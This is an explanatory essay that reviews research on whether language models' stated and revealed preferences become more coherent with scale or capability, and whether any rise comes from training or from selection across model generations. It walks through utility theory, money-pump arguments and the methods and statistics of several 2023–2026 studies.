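# Do language models' preferences grow more coherent with scale because of training alone, or because of selection across model generations?

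## What does it mean for a language model's preferences to be coherent, and what is in dispute?

A large language model is a computer program that learns from a very large body of text and then produces text. Researchers can describe two states of the world to a model, ask which it would prefer, and repeat this with many pairs. *Preference coherence* is the degree to which the model's choices fit together as if they came from a single ordering of outcomes from best to worst.

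Some researchers report that preferences become more coherent as models grow larger or more capable. Others, using newer models or different tests, find only a partial increase or none. Where coherence does increase, the training of each model may be the cause, or the increase may have built up over the years because developers kept and copied models with more coherent preferences.

Researchers usually measure a model's preferences with a *forced choice*, a question that makes the model pick one of two options. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) use outcomes such as "You receive a pet parrot" and "AIs gain the legal right to own property", and tell the model to reply with only "A" or "B". They repeat each question and swap the order of the options, since the model's answers may vary. This method collects *stated preferences*, or what the model says it prefers. A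 *revealed preference* is what the model chooses when it must act on the choice, and it can differ from the stated one. Neither term assumes that the model has an inner life. In this literature, "the model prefers x to y" means roughly that it picks x over y more often than not.

### From choices to numbers

Coherence requires preferences to be *complete* and *transitive*. Dean's lecture slides for economics students, *A Representation Theorem for Utility Maximization*, give the example of Croft, who chooses Jaffa Cakes over a Kit Kat, a Kit Kat over Lays crisps, and Jaffa Cakes over Lays. Croft's preferences are complete because, for any two of these snacks, Croft either prefers one or considers them equally good. They are transitive because Croft prefers Jaffa Cakes to the Kit Kat and the Kit Kat to Lays, and also prefers Jaffa Cakes to Lays. If Croft had chosen Lays over Jaffa Cakes, the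 choices would have formed a *preference cycle*, in which every snack loses to another.

A *utility function* gives each outcome a number so that the preferred outcome in any pair has the higher number. The numbers 3, 2 and 1 work for Croft's preferences. No numbers work for the cycle, because Jaffa Cakes would need a higher number than the Kit Kat, the Kit Kat a higher number than Lays, and Lays a higher number than Jaffa Cakes, so the number for Jaffa Cakes would have to be higher than itself.

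Mazeika and colleagues call preferences coherent when they are complete and transitive. For a finite list of outcomes, a utility function requires only these two properties, and Dean proves this by adding outcomes one at a time. The first outcome can have any number. Completeness guarantees that each new outcome can be compared with every outcome already on the list. If it ties with one of them, it takes the same number. If it is better than all of them, it takes the highest number plus one, and if it is worse than all of them, it takes the lowest number minus one. Otherwise, it takes the midpoint between the lowest number among the better outcomes and the highest number among the worse ones. Transitivity guarantees a gap between those two numbers, because every outcome better than the new one is also better than every outcome worse than the new one.

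A quicker way to see this is to count how many outcomes are worse than each one, since a better outcome has more outcomes below it. Jaffa Cakes beat two snacks, the Kit Kat beats one and Lays beat none, which gives them utilities of 2, 1 and 0. *An Elementary Proof That Well-Behaved Utility Functions Exist* (Voorneveld and Weibull, 2016) turns this idea into a general construction.

It does not matter that these numbers differ from 3, 2 and 1. As Dean points out, 100,000, −1 and −2 would work equally well, because choices of this kind show only the order in which Croft ranks the options. They cannot show that Croft likes Jaffa Cakes three times as much as Lays. A study that reports the *size* of a language model's utilities therefore needs richer data, such as how often the model picks each option when asked repeatedly, and an assumption about how those frequencies relate to utility.

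Real choosers, human or otherwise, rarely satisfy both completeness and transitivity in full, so researchers measure how close they come. To test transitivity, they sample three outcomes and check whether the model's choices between the three pairs form a cycle. Completeness is harder to measure, because a forced choice leaves the model no way to decline. Mazeika and colleagues use *decisiveness* as a proxy, meaning how far a model's choice probabilities lie from 50:50 over repeated questions. This proxy is loose because a model that splits evenly between two outcomes may be indifferent between them, which satisfies completeness, or may have no settled ranking of the pair at all.

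A missing ranking is not clearly a fault. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) observes that someone who knows which of five objects she likes best has no need to rank the other four. According to the encyclopedia's *Decision Theory* entry, many hold that rationality does not require completeness, and most decision theorists ask only that a person could fill the gaps without breaking conditions such as transitivity. On this view, a low decisiveness score is not the plain contradiction that a cycle of strict preferences is.

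### Why coherence might pay

Suppose Croft does have the cycle, preferring Lays to Jaffa Cakes, and will pay ten cents for any swap to a preferred snack, like the stamp collector with cyclic tastes in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. Croft starts with Jaffa Cakes and gives them to a trader, along with ten cents, for Lays. Croft then pays ten cents to swap the Lays for a Kit Kat, and ten more to swap the Kit Kat for Jaffa Cakes. Croft now has Jaffa Cakes again but is thirty cents poorer, and the trader can repeat this series of trades, which is called a *money pump*.

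The philosophical monograph *Money-Pump Arguments* grants that if Croft knew all the offers in advance, Croft would take the Lays and stop. But it also describes a pump that works despite foresight. The trader first offers to let Croft keep the Jaffa Cakes for good, for a small fee. If Croft refuses, the trader offers the Kit Kat, and if Croft refuses that too, the Lays. Croft reasons backwards. At the last offer, Croft would take the Lays over the Jaffa Cakes. The middle offer is therefore a choice between the Kit Kat and the Lays, and Croft would take the Kit Kat. That makes the opening offer a choice between the Kit Kat and the Jaffa Cakes minus the fee, so Croft pays to keep the Jaffa Cakes, even though refusing every offer would have kept them for free.

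Arguments like these lead many people to expect capable agents to be coherent. But they show only that incoherence leads to losses, which change nothing unless something responds to them. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (2021), a page from a research group that studies the future of AI, lists what an agent would need in order to reform itself. It would have to detect the inconsistency, stand to lose enough for the problem to take priority, treat the loss as a reason to become coherent, and be able to alter its own preferences. A language model answering a questionnaire hardly fits this description, because it loses nothing when its preferences form a cycle and answering does not change it.

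Agents can also become coherent without reforming themselves. In *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, Grace (2021) writes that the processes that produce an agent may favour coherence, and that coherent agents may outcompete incoherent ones. She also says that nobody knows how strong these forces are. For language models, we therefore have to look at how developers make them.

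### Training runs, generations and lineages

A language model consists largely of *weights*, or parameters, the very large set of numbers that determine what text it produces in response to its input. Training adjusts these numbers. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) divides training into two main stages. In *pre-training*, the model learns to predict vast amounts of text, over weeks or months and on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. In *post-training*, developers prepare the model for use by giving it examples to imitate, rewarding outputs that human raters like, and rewarding correct answers to mathematics or programming problems. A *training run* is the whole process that produces one model, from pre-training to the last post-training step.

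*Scale* means the parameters, data and computing power used in a training run. *Capability* means performance on benchmarks, which are standard tests. The two tend to rise together, but a well-trained small model can outscore an older, larger one, so a property that increases with capability does not necessarily increase with scale.

*Distillation* trains one model on the outputs of another. A strong "teacher" model answers a set of prompts, and a "student" model, usually smaller, learns to reproduce the answers. The student learns from the text alone and does not need the teacher's weights. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* mentions researchers who fine-tuned highly capable models this way with as few as 1,000 examples.

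A *generation* is a round of released models. A *lineage* is a chain of models in which each takes weights, data or methods from earlier ones. A developer who continues to train last year's model passes on its weights. One who distils it into a new model passes on data, and one who trains a new model from scratch with a proven recipe passes on only methods. Lineages can fork, when one teacher has many students, and merge, when a student learns from several teachers.

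### Two explanations of a rise

One explanation is that coherence develops within each training run as a by-product of capability. As a model gets better at predicting text and completing tasks, it also gets better at telling outcomes apart and comparing them, so its choices contradict one another less. If this is right, a large model trained from scratch would have coherent preferences even if no other language model had ever existed.

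The rival explanation is that coherence builds up from one training run to the next, because models differ in how coherent they are, developers keep, copy and build on the more coherent ones, and later models resemble them. This is *selection across generations*, meaning change that occurs because models with some trait leave more successors than models without it. Developers need not be aiming for coherence; it would be enough if the more coherent models happened to make better products.

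Training also selects, in a sense, so the word "selection" can be confusing here. *Gradient descent*, the procedure that adjusts a model's weights, makes a series of small changes, each calculated to reduce the model's errors. If weights that produce self-defeating behaviour do worse in training, gradient descent will tend to move away from them. *Agency and Coherence*, a blog post whose author labels it "spitballing", compares this to a population of replicators with random reflexes, in which those that keep undoing their own work fare worse. The post supposes that gradient descent puts similar pressure on a model, though less than the replicators would face from rivals that exploit their mistakes.

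Gradient descent resembles selection in some respects, but it repeatedly adjusts one set of weights, and the settings it replaces leave no separate descendants. Selection across generations requires several finished models that leave different numbers of successors, and those successors must resemble them. Evidence that gradient descent favours coherent behaviour therefore supports the training explanation but not selection across generations.

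Some cases are close to the line between training and selection across generations. Developers typically alternate between post-training and testing until a model meets their specifications, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. They may discard versions that do badly. Although people choose which version to keep, the choice is part of producing one model, so it counts as part of the training run. It becomes selection across generations only if the version they keep supplies weights, data or methods to later models and the discarded ones do not.

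### Three claims that come apart

Discussion of this subject often runs together the following claims:

1. Preference coherence rises with scale.
2. It rises without anyone training for it.
3. Selection across generations is not needed to explain the rise.

The claim about scale is the only one researchers can test by measurement alone, and they disagree about it. Mazeika and colleagues reported in 2025 that coherence rises with scale, and *AI Revealed Preferences* (2026) finds fewer preference cycles among more capable models. *Incoherent Values?* (2026) instead tests whether a model's preferences move consistently in one direction as a parameter of the situation changes. On that measure, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 does worse than its smaller version, GPT-5.4-Mini. The answer may well depend on the measure, and on whether researchers rank the models by scale or by benchmark score.

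Outsiders can rarely check whether developers trained a model for coherence, because they publish little about how they build their most advanced models. Mazeika and colleagues call the value systems they find "emergent", which suggests that developers did not deliberately train for them. Post-training could still reward consistency indirectly, for instance if human raters give lower scores to a model that contradicts itself.

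Selection across model generations could make coherence rise with scale even if nobody trains for it. A developer might train ten models a year, keep the best assistant, and distil the next year's ten, each somewhat larger, from that one. If the best assistants also happened to contradict themselves least, coherence would rise with scale over five years, even though the training never rewarded consistent choices. Another developer could produce the same trend without selection by penalising contradictions in post-training and spending more on this for larger models. The two causes could also combine, with the penalty adding a small gain in each run and only the most consistent models being used to produce the next generation. Coherence would then rise with scale, but neither training alone nor selection alone would explain the rise.

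Selection is not needed to explain the rise in coherence if training alone would produce all of it, though selection may still have contributed. If training alone would produce only part of the rise, something else must explain the rest. That could be selection across model generations, but there are other candidates, such as better data that most developers adopted at about the same time.

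## What did the first large study find as models grew?

To find out whether coherence rises with scale, researchers have to give the same test to many models. An early study by Chen, Liu and colleagues (2023), *The Emergence of Economic Rationality of GPT*, tested only GPT-3.5-Turbo, the model that then powered ChatGPT. In each task, the model divided 100 points between two goods, such as meat and tomatoes, whose prices changed from task to task. Each observation consisted of 25 tasks, and the researchers collected 100 observations in each of four domains: risky assets, payments now or a month later, payments to oneself or to a stranger, and food.

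Choices like these can contradict one another, much as the choices in a preference cycle do. Suppose a shopper buys basket 1 on a day when basket 2 costs less, and buys basket 2 on a day when basket 1 costs less. No utility function that increases with quantity fits both purchases. Chen and colleagues measured how far they would have to shrink the budgets to remove all such contradictions. A score of 1 means no shrinking is needed, and 0.95 means 5% is enough. GPT-3.5-Turbo averaged between 0.997 and 0.999 in the four domains, while people who did the same tasks averaged between 0.963 and 0.985.

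These scores depended heavily on how the questions were asked. When the researchers quoted prices as points per unit instead of units per point, without changing the budget, GPT-3.5-Turbo's average for payments to oneself or a stranger fell from 0.997 to 0.698. When the model had to pick one of eleven ready-made baskets, its average for food fell from 0.999 to 0.780. Chen and colleagues did not compare models of different sizes, so their results can't show whether scores change with model size. Budgets with two goods also don't show whether a model can rank very different things, such as a pet parrot and a change in the law.

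Mazeika and colleagues addressed both problems in *Utility Engineering*, which appeared as a preprint in February 2025 and later that year at NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference.

### How they put the questions

Their list has 500 outcomes, including "You receive a kayak", "Global poverty rates decline by 10%" and "You become a fry cook at McDonald's". They report testing 5 proprietary models and 18 open ones, whose weights anyone can download, though their appendix lists 28 open models. The open models range from Qwen2.5 0.5B, with half a billion parameters, to Llama 3.1 405B, with 405 billion. All are chat models, which means they had already gone through post-training.

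Mazeika and colleagues presented models with two outcomes, each described as an observation about the world, and asked, "Which implied state of the world would you prefer?" They put every question 20 times, ten times in each order, and pooled the answers. Pooling matters because some models favour one letter regardless of which option it labels. Offered $3,000 or a car, GPT-4o answered "A" whichever option came first, so the pooled result was an even split. But in both orders it chose the money when the sum was $10,000 and the car when the sum was $1,000. The researchers therefore interpreted the repeated "A" as a sign of indifference, though others could dispute this.

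With 500 outcomes there are 124,750 pairs, which is too many to ask about 20 times each. The researchers used 8,965 of them, or about 7%, and chose most of these as they went along. They began with a few random comparisons for each outcome and made a rough estimate of the utilities. Then they repeatedly added pairs whose estimated utilities were close together, because comparing outcomes with very different utilities reveals little about either. They also favoured outcomes that had so far appeared in few comparisons. The choice of pairs depended on each model's answers, so different models were asked about different pairs.

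### From answers to utilities

A plain utility function cannot describe a model that picks the kayak over the mug 15 times out of 20, because it allows only "always", "never" or a tie. Mazeika and colleagues use a *Thurstonian model*, which gives each outcome a normally distributed utility with its own mean and variance. The utility of the kayak thus varies from one question to the next, following a bell curve around its average. The probability of choosing outcome x over outcome y is

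P(x over y) = Φ((μx − μy) / √(σx² + σy²))

Here μx and μy are the mean utilities of the two outcomes, and σx² and σy² are the variances of those utilities. Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. Φ(z) is the probability that a random draw from a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1 falls below z, so Φ(0) is 0.5.

The formula follows from the assumption that the model picks x whenever x's utility on that occasion is higher than y's. If the two utilities vary independently, their difference also follows a bell curve, with mean μx − μy and variance σx² + σy². Dividing this mean by the square root of the variance gives the number of standard deviations by which the average difference exceeds zero, and Φ converts that number into the probability that the model picks x.

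Suppose the kayak has a mean utility of 0.8 and a variance of 0.36, and the mug has a mean of 0.2 and a variance of 0.64. The means differ by 0.6, and the variances add up to 1, whose square root is 1, so the probability of choosing the kayak is Φ(0.6/1), or about 73%. If both variances were four times as large, they would add up to 4, whose square root is 2, and the probability would fall to Φ(0.6/2), or about 62%, even though the mean utilities had not changed.

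Under this formula, a model picks x more often than y exactly when x has the higher mean. A Thurstonian model never predicts a preference cycle, because no set of numbers can fit one. If a language model's choices contain many cycles, even the best-fitting utilities will mispredict some of them, so the researchers can use the quality of the fit to measure coherence.

Fitting the utilities adjusts 1,000 numbers, a mean and a variance for each outcome. With so many numbers, the fit could partly reflect accidents in the data. Mazeika and colleagues therefore set aside randomly chosen pairs from the fitting and check whether the fitted utilities correctly predict which outcome in each pair the language model picked more often. The share of correct predictions is the *held-out accuracy*. It ignores the size of the majority, so a pair that splits 55 to 45 counts as much as one that splits 95 to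 5.

### Decisiveness, cycles and fit

The researchers also scored a program that answers "A" or "B" at random. The table compares its results with GPT-4o's and gives each measure's correlation with accuracy on MMLU, a benchmark of multiple-choice questions on academic and professional subjects.

| Measure | Random answers | GPT-4o | Correlation with MMLU across models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decisiveness (average share of answers that go to the more popular option) | 58.7% | 90.3% | 87.3% |
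| Probability that three outcomes form a cycle | about 33% | about 2.5% | −78.7% (on a logarithmic scale) |
| Held-out accuracy of the fitted utilities | 50.3% | 92.0% | 75.6% |

Random answers score 58.7% on decisiveness rather than 50%, because 20 coin tosses usually don't split evenly. This makes 58.7% the baseline for judging any model's decisiveness. The reported rate of cycles for random answers, about 33%, is harder to explain. Comparing three options in pairs has eight possible outcomes, two of which are cycles, so coin tosses should produce a cycle about 25% of the time. The difference may come from how the researchers count ties.

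Mazeika and colleagues write that the probability of a cycle drops below 1% for the largest models. They give an exact figure only for GPT-4o, a base-10 logarithm of −1.61, or about 2.5%. GPT-4o has the highest MMLU score of the 21 models ranked in one of their charts, so the figure below 1% must come from other models, which they do not name. GPT-4o's preferences still contain far fewer cycles than random answers would produce.

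A correlation of 100% would mean that all the models lie exactly on a rising straight line, and −100% that they lie on a falling one. All three measures thus move towards coherence as MMLU scores rise, but the correlation is weakest for held-out accuracy, the measure central to the researchers' case. Squaring that correlation of 75.6% shows that a straight-line relationship with MMLU scores accounts for 57% of the variation in held-out accuracy, and the rest reflects other differences between the models.

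The sample of 23 models is also small. If it were random, a standard calculation would put the true correlation for held-out accuracy between about 50% and 89%, so a trend very likely exists, but its strength is uncertain. The uncertainty is probably greater than this range suggests, because many of the models belong to the same few families, such as Llama and Qwen. Models in one family share data and methods, so seven Qwen models provide less evidence than seven unrelated ones.

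### Lotteries, plans and delays

A model could rank outcomes consistently and still handle risk badly. Mazeika and colleagues test for this using *lotteries*, which assign a probability to each of several outcomes. A model has the *expected-utility property* if the utility of a lottery equals the average utility of its outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. This test is stricter than checking for cycles because it depends on the distances between utilities, which the Thurstonian model provides, as well as on their order.

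As models' MMLU scores rise, the utilities they assign to lotteries move closer to the expected utilities of the possible outcomes. Suppose a model assigns a utility of 1.0 to $100 and −0.6 to nothing. A lottery with a 50% chance of each should then have a utility of 0.2. The researchers also fit a utility to the lottery directly, using forced choices between it and other outcomes. If this utility is 0.5, the error is 0.3. The average error falls as MMLU scores rise, with a correlation of −87.4%, but it stays above zero, since the chart's scale for these errors runs from 0.3 to 1.0.

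Other lotteries are implicit, with no probabilities stated in the question. For example, "A Democrat wins the U.S. presidency in 2028" covers victories by several possible candidates, so its utility should be close to the weighted average of the utilities of those victories. The errors fall here too, but the correlation is only −67.6%. Mazeika and colleagues take this as a sign that the models use information they have learned about the events and don't just plug stated probabilities into a formula.

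Both tests probably measure skill as well as preference. A model that is poor at arithmetic may misjudge a lottery with stated odds, and one that knows little about American politics may misjudge who is likely to win. MMLU scores also depend on arithmetic and general knowledge. Some of the improvement could therefore come from better estimates of the odds rather than from more coherent preferences.

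The study also tested whether models value things as means to an end, using 20 small scenarios, each with two starting points and two possible endings. In one, Bob has a 70% chance of promotion if he works hard for it and a 20% chance if he does not, and otherwise he burns out and leaves. If hard work matters only for where it leads, its utility should follow from the utilities of the two endings and their probabilities. The gap between the models' utilities and this pattern narrowed as MMLU scores rose, with a correlation of −55.6%. When the researchers substituted unrealistic probabilities, so that hard work made promotion less likely, the gaps were much larger and the correlation was only 13.4%. The models' utilities therefore do not fit just any set of probabilities.

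The results for choices over time were less straightforward. The researchers offered each model $1,000 now or a different sum 1 to 60 months later, and worked out how steeply it discounted the future. Models with higher MMLU scores tended to make choices that better fitted *hyperbolic* discounting, in which value falls quickly over the first months and more slowly afterwards. The correlation between MMLU score and the error of the hyperbolic fit was −57.6%. For *exponential* discounting, in which value falls by the same proportion every month, the correlation was 9.3%, which is close to no trend.

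Economists usually treat exponential discounting as the consistent pattern, because hyperbolic discounting can reverse a preference as time passes. Someone who discounts hyperbolically may prefer $1,100 in 13 months to $1,000 in 12 months, but a year later take the $1,000 immediately rather than wait another month for the $1,100. People often discount this way, and Mazeika and colleagues note that the models' discounting resembles theirs. By this standard, more capable models do not become more coherent. This evidence is indirect, because every question included an immediate payment and therefore could not reveal a reversal. The researchers also left out models whose answers did not yield a consistent discount curve.

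### Does the result depend on the wording?

Since a change in how Chen and colleagues quoted prices had such a large effect on GPT-3.5-Turbo, we might worry that the utilities in the larger study depend on its wording too. Mazeika and colleagues checked this by measuring the utilities again under five kinds of change:

- They translated the questions, giving versions in English, Arabic, Chinese, French, Korean, Russian and Spanish.
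- They altered the capitals, punctuation and spacing, and added typing errors.
- They rephrased the question, for example as "Which of these choices would you select?"
- They replaced the labels "A" and "B" with others, such as "Red" and "Blue" or "1" and "2".
- They placed the question after long passages of unrelated software code and bug reports.

They then correlated the utilities from each version with those from the others. The correlations were high throughout, unlike those with the randomly generated utilities they included for comparison. Changing the *temperature*, which controls how random a model's answers are, also made almost no difference, with correlations above 99%.

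However, the paper reports these results only for GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini. Both are in the upper part of the MMLU ranking, so the checks show that two fairly capable models give similar answers when the wording changes, but not whether the trend across models would hold. A weak model might struggle with the labels "A" and "B" but give orderly answers when it can name the outcome it prefers. Its coherence would then look low because of the format, and a different format would make the rise from weak to strong models less steep. To rule this out, researchers would have to repeat the checks on the weak models.

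The researchers also mention that each model may assume a different starting point, which is another limitation. For instance, a model that assumes cancer already has a cure will place little value on news of one. This makes it harder to compare what different models value. It is less of a problem for coherence, which depends only on whether each model's own choices fit together.

### Scale or capability?

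Mazeika and colleagues describe their main finding as a rise with scale, and their main chart is headed "Coherent Preferences Emerge With Scale". However, the chart's horizontal axis shows accuracy on MMLU, a measure of capability, and all the correlations above also use MMLU accuracy. In *Utility Engineering and EnigmaEval*, a newsletter from the Center for AI Safety, where most of the researchers work, the text also describes the rise as an effect of scale, while the chart's caption refers to accuracy on MMLU. The researchers may have used MMLU because companies such as OpenAI do not publish the number of parameters in their recent models, whereas anyone with access to a model can run a benchmark test on it.

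When models are ordered by MMLU score, one can rank higher by being newer as well as by being larger. In the chart that ranks 21 models this way, Google's Gemma 2 2B comes above Meta's Llama 2 13B, which is a year older and has several times as many parameters. Llama 3.3 70B comes above Llama 3.1 70B, an earlier model of the same size.

Coherence could rise with MMLU score because larger models are more coherent than smaller ones from the same generation, or because each new generation is more coherent than the last, regardless of size. The correlations are consistent with both explanations, but only the first would show that coherence rises with scale. MMLU and the preference test also share a format, in which a model reads several options and replies with a letter. A model that handles this format badly will tend to score low on both, which could strengthen the correlation.

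The study includes seven Qwen2.5 models, from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, all from the same developer and generation. Comparing these seven would come much closer to showing the effect of scale, but Mazeika and colleagues report the correlations only for all the models together.

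## Do newer models and other tests show the same rise?

Mazeika and colleagues tested models released before February 2025 and measured only stated preferences. Two studies from 2026 used newer models and different tests, and their results conflict. *AI Revealed Preferences* finds the same rise in models that had to carry out the tasks they chose, but *Incoherent Values?* concludes that coherence does not come with capability.

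### Choosing a task and then doing it

*AI Revealed Preferences* tested 20 models from 10 providers, from Llama 3.1 8B to GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. In one experiment, a model read two questions, wrote "A" or "B" on the first line and then answered the question it had picked. Of the 200 questions, 180 came from the question-and-answer site Quora. The researchers designed the other 20 to elicit the kind of essay that models write when they are free to write about anything.

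In another experiment, a model chose between two work tasks from GDPval, an OpenAI benchmark based on real occupations, and started on the one it chose. To save money, the researchers stopped it after 300 tokens (words or parts of words), but the model could not know this when it chose. These choices count as revealed preferences, although the stakes are low because the choice only affects which text the model writes.

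The questions fall into ten categories of 20. The researchers compared question 1 in each category with question 1 in every other category, did the same for question 2, and so on. This gives 20 groups of ten questions, with 900 pairs and 2,400 sets of three in total. The work tasks fall into nine sectors and give 720 pairs and 1,680 sets of three. The cycle probability is the share of these sets that form a cycle.

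The researchers also measured decisiveness, which they called "preference strength". They fitted a *Bradley–Terry model*, which is simpler than the related Thurstonian model because it gives each option a score but no variance of its own. They added a term for any tendency to favour the option in first or second place. Preference strength is the average distance of the fitted probabilities from 50% once that tendency is removed. A language model would score 0.3 if the fitted probability of its preferred option were 80% in every pair.

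Many recent models score close to the maximum on MMLU, so it no longer separates them well. The researchers instead ranked the models by the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines several benchmarks and on which these 20 models score from 12 to 57. The table shows correlations with this index as decimals, so −0.67 means the same as −67% in Mazeika and colleagues' results. The paper gives no intervals, so the 95% ranges in brackets come from a standard calculation that treats the models as a random sample.

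| Measure | All 20 models | Without models that have a strong position bias |
|---|---|---|
| Cycle probability, questions (logarithmic scale) | −0.67 (−0.86 to −0.32) | −0.60 (−0.86 to −0.10), 14 models |
| Strength, questions | 0.51 (0.09 to 0.78) | not reported |
| Cycle probability, work tasks (logarithmic scale) | −0.41 to −0.63 on six other indices | −0.25 (−0.70 to 0.35), 13 models |
| Strength, work tasks | 0.55 (0.14 to 0.80) | not reported |

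The last column matters because *position bias*, a tendency to pick whichever option comes first or whichever comes second, can produce cycles in this study. The researchers put the options in random order, so if a model always picks the first one, its choices are effectively random and about 25% of the sets of three will form cycles. Mazeika and colleagues' study pooled the answers from both orders, so the same model would look indifferent between the options.

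Some of the biases are very large. For example, Llama 3.3 70B favoured the first of two work tasks by odds of about 257 to 1. The researchers therefore repeated the analysis without any model that would pick its favoured position at least 76% of the time when the two options were equally good. The trend for questions weakened only a little, but the trend for work tasks shrank to −0.25, which is compatible with no trend.

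The researchers nevertheless prefer the results for all 20 models, because contradictory choices are incoherent whatever causes them. That is reasonable for measuring how orderly a model's behaviour is. But we can't learn which tasks a model prefers from its bias towards the first option, and when the most biased models are excluded, cycles still clearly fall only in the question data.

Some of the apparent effect of capability may be an effect of *reasoning*, in which a model writes out intermediate steps before it answers. The six least capable models in this study all ran without reasoning, while the six most capable either always reasoned or could decide to. In the question experiment, the average position bias of the models without reasoning was large enough to give the favoured position a 79% chance of being chosen between equally good options, compared with about 63% for the others.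 All six models that the researchers excluded from the question data ran without reasoning. The researchers do not report the cycle results for the two groups separately.

The fall in cycles on the question data does not depend on the choice of index. With six alternatives, the correlation ranges from −0.64 to −0.82. One of the six is the model's release date, which gives −0.69. Cycles therefore decline about as reliably with release date as with capability, and 20 models are too few to separate the two. The researchers do not call any of these variables the cause, and they did not test the effect of size.

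### Making an outcome better in seven steps

*Incoherent Values?* takes outcomes from Mazeika and colleagues' list and builds a *ladder* of seven versions of each. Step 4 is the original outcome, steps 1 to 3 are worse in one respect, and steps 5 to 7 are better in the same respect. One example in the paper's instructions is a generator whose quality ranges from poor to excellent. The paper leaves out outcomes that vary only in number, such as sums of money, and those with no obvious better or worse version.

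Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the ladders, and people checked them and chose 35 for revision. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then judged the ladders in three tests. It compared the steps in pairs, looked for steps that changed more than the intended property, and ranked all seven steps at once. Of 146 ladders, 100 passed all three tests.

Each model then compared every step of every ladder with the same 30 outcomes, 20 times per pair, ten in each order. Each combination of a ladder and an outcome gives a curve of seven win rates, for a total of 3,000 curves per model. A curve is *strictly monotonic* if the win rate never falls from one step to the next, though it may stay level.

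Suppose the fixed outcome is a kayak. If a model picks the generator 2, 4, 7, 10, 13, 16 and 18 times out of 20 as the generator's quality improves, the curve passes. If the sixth count is 12 instead of 16, the curve fails, because the model picked the generator one fewer time at step 6 than at step 5.

The researchers tested ten models, six of them both with and without reasoning, and report these as 16 models. On average, 59.5% of the curves are strictly monotonic according to the paper's table, though a chart caption gives 58.1%. The scores range from 10.1% for a version of GLM-4.5 with only pre-training to 80.1% for Claude Opus 4.6 with reasoning. The researchers would expect nearly 100% from a coherent model and conclude that earlier work overstated how coherent models are.

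### What does a failed curve prove?

A curve fails if it dips at any of the six steps up the ladder. If each step had an 8% chance of a dip, independently of the others, about 39% of the curves would fail, close to the study's average failure rate. So we need to know how often a coherent model would produce a dip by accident.

A model whose true chances of picking the generator are 10%, 20%, 35%, 50%, 65%, 80% and 90% would be perfectly coherent, because the chance rises at every step. But 20 answers give only a rough estimate of each chance, just as 20 tosses of a fair coin often produce 9 or 12 heads. If the answers are independent, the binomial distribution gives a 42% probability that all seven counts come out in the right order, so this coherent model would fail the test 58% of the time.

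However, the answers in the study were probably far from independent. The researchers set the temperature to 0, so a model gives its most probable answer each time. Repeating a question ten times in the same order should then give nearly the same letter every time, so the 20 answers contain little more information than two. Chance would cause fewer dips than in the calculation, and more of them would come from real changes in a model's answer when the wording of the outcome changes. The paper's appendix defines a resampling test that could show how many dips are due to chance, but the paper reports no results from it.

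Even a real dip doesn't necessarily mean that the model's preferences contradict each other. The researchers motivate their test with a preference cycle, in which a model prefers the original generator to the kayak, a better generator to the original, and the kayak to the better generator. This cycle occurs only if the generator's win rate against the kayak falls from above 50% to below 50% as the generator improves. In the failing curve above, the win rate falls from 13 to 12 out of 20, so the model still prefers both generators to the kayak.

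The Thurstonian model that Mazeika and colleagues fitted can produce such dips. Suppose the kayak's utility has a mean of 0 and a variance of 0.5. Step 5 has a mean of 1.0 and the same variance, so it beats the kayak with probability Φ(1.0/1), or 84%. Step 6 has a higher mean of 1.1 but also a higher variance of 1.5, so its probability is Φ(1.1/√2), or 78%. The win rate falls although the mean utility rises, so a curve can fail even when the choices follow a utility function of this kind.

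Some uninformative curves also pass the test. If a model never picks the generator, its win rate is 0 at all seven steps, and the curve passes because it never falls. Such a curve doesn't show that the model responds to quality, though never picking the generator may be sensible if the fixed outcome is much better than any generator. Claude Opus 4.6 with reasoning has the highest score for strict monotonicity, but only 58.0% of its curves show a statistically significant upward trend, so at least 22% pass without one. The researchers also note that its average curve is unusually flat.

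They report two further measures, on which the models do much better than on strict monotonicity. One is *isotonic R²*, which measures how closely a curve follows the nearest curve that only rises or only falls, with 1 as a perfect match. The failing curve above scores 0.997, because replacing its 13 and 12 with two values of 12.5 would remove the dip. The average across the 16 configurations is 0.93. Curves made of seven random numbers would average between 0.27 and 0.53, so the models' curves are far more orderly than noise.

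This softens the conclusion less than it seems to, because isotonic R² also gives high scores to curves that fall steadily. The pre-trained version of GLM-4.5 scores 0.964 on isotonic R², although only 10.1% of its curves pass the strict test. The researchers attribute this to curves that run in the wrong direction.

For the other measure, the researchers hid 20% of the comparisons, fitted a formula to the rest and tested whether a ladder's steps helped predict the hidden choices. Averaged over the configurations, they helped for 95% of the ladders. But this measure has the same weakness as the first, because a curve that falls steadily helps prediction as much as one that rises, and the pre-trained GLM-4.5 scores highest on it, at 99%. Together, the two measures show that models' choices change in a fairly orderly way as an outcome improves, though not always in the expected direction. The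 study establishes that the curves are rougher than a smooth scale of value would produce, but not that models' preferences are full of cycles.

### Does a larger GPT-5.4 do better?

The main evidence in *Incoherent Values?* against a rise with scale comes from three sizes of GPT-5.4, of which Nano is the smallest and Standard the largest. The models compared each step of a ladder with the 30 fixed outcomes. They also compared the steps directly with one another, in 21 pairs, each in both orders. The lower two rows of the table give the share of ladders in which all 42 of these direct comparisons followed the intended order.

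| Result | Nano | Mini | Standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strictly monotonic curves, without reasoning | 25.3% | 54.1% | 41.3% |
| Strictly monotonic curves, with reasoning | 58.2% | 74.3% | 58.6% |
| Ladders with all 42 answers in order, without reasoning | 24% | 56% | 70% |
| Ladders with all 42 answers in order, with reasoning | 64% | 79% | 85% |

Mini scores 13 points higher than Standard on strict monotonicity without reasoning, and 16 points higher with it. The researchers suspect that distillation made the smaller model more coherent. They also point out that some much smaller models do as well as GPT-5.4. Without reasoning, Llama 3.1 8B scores 60.0% and Ministral 3B scores 58.2%.

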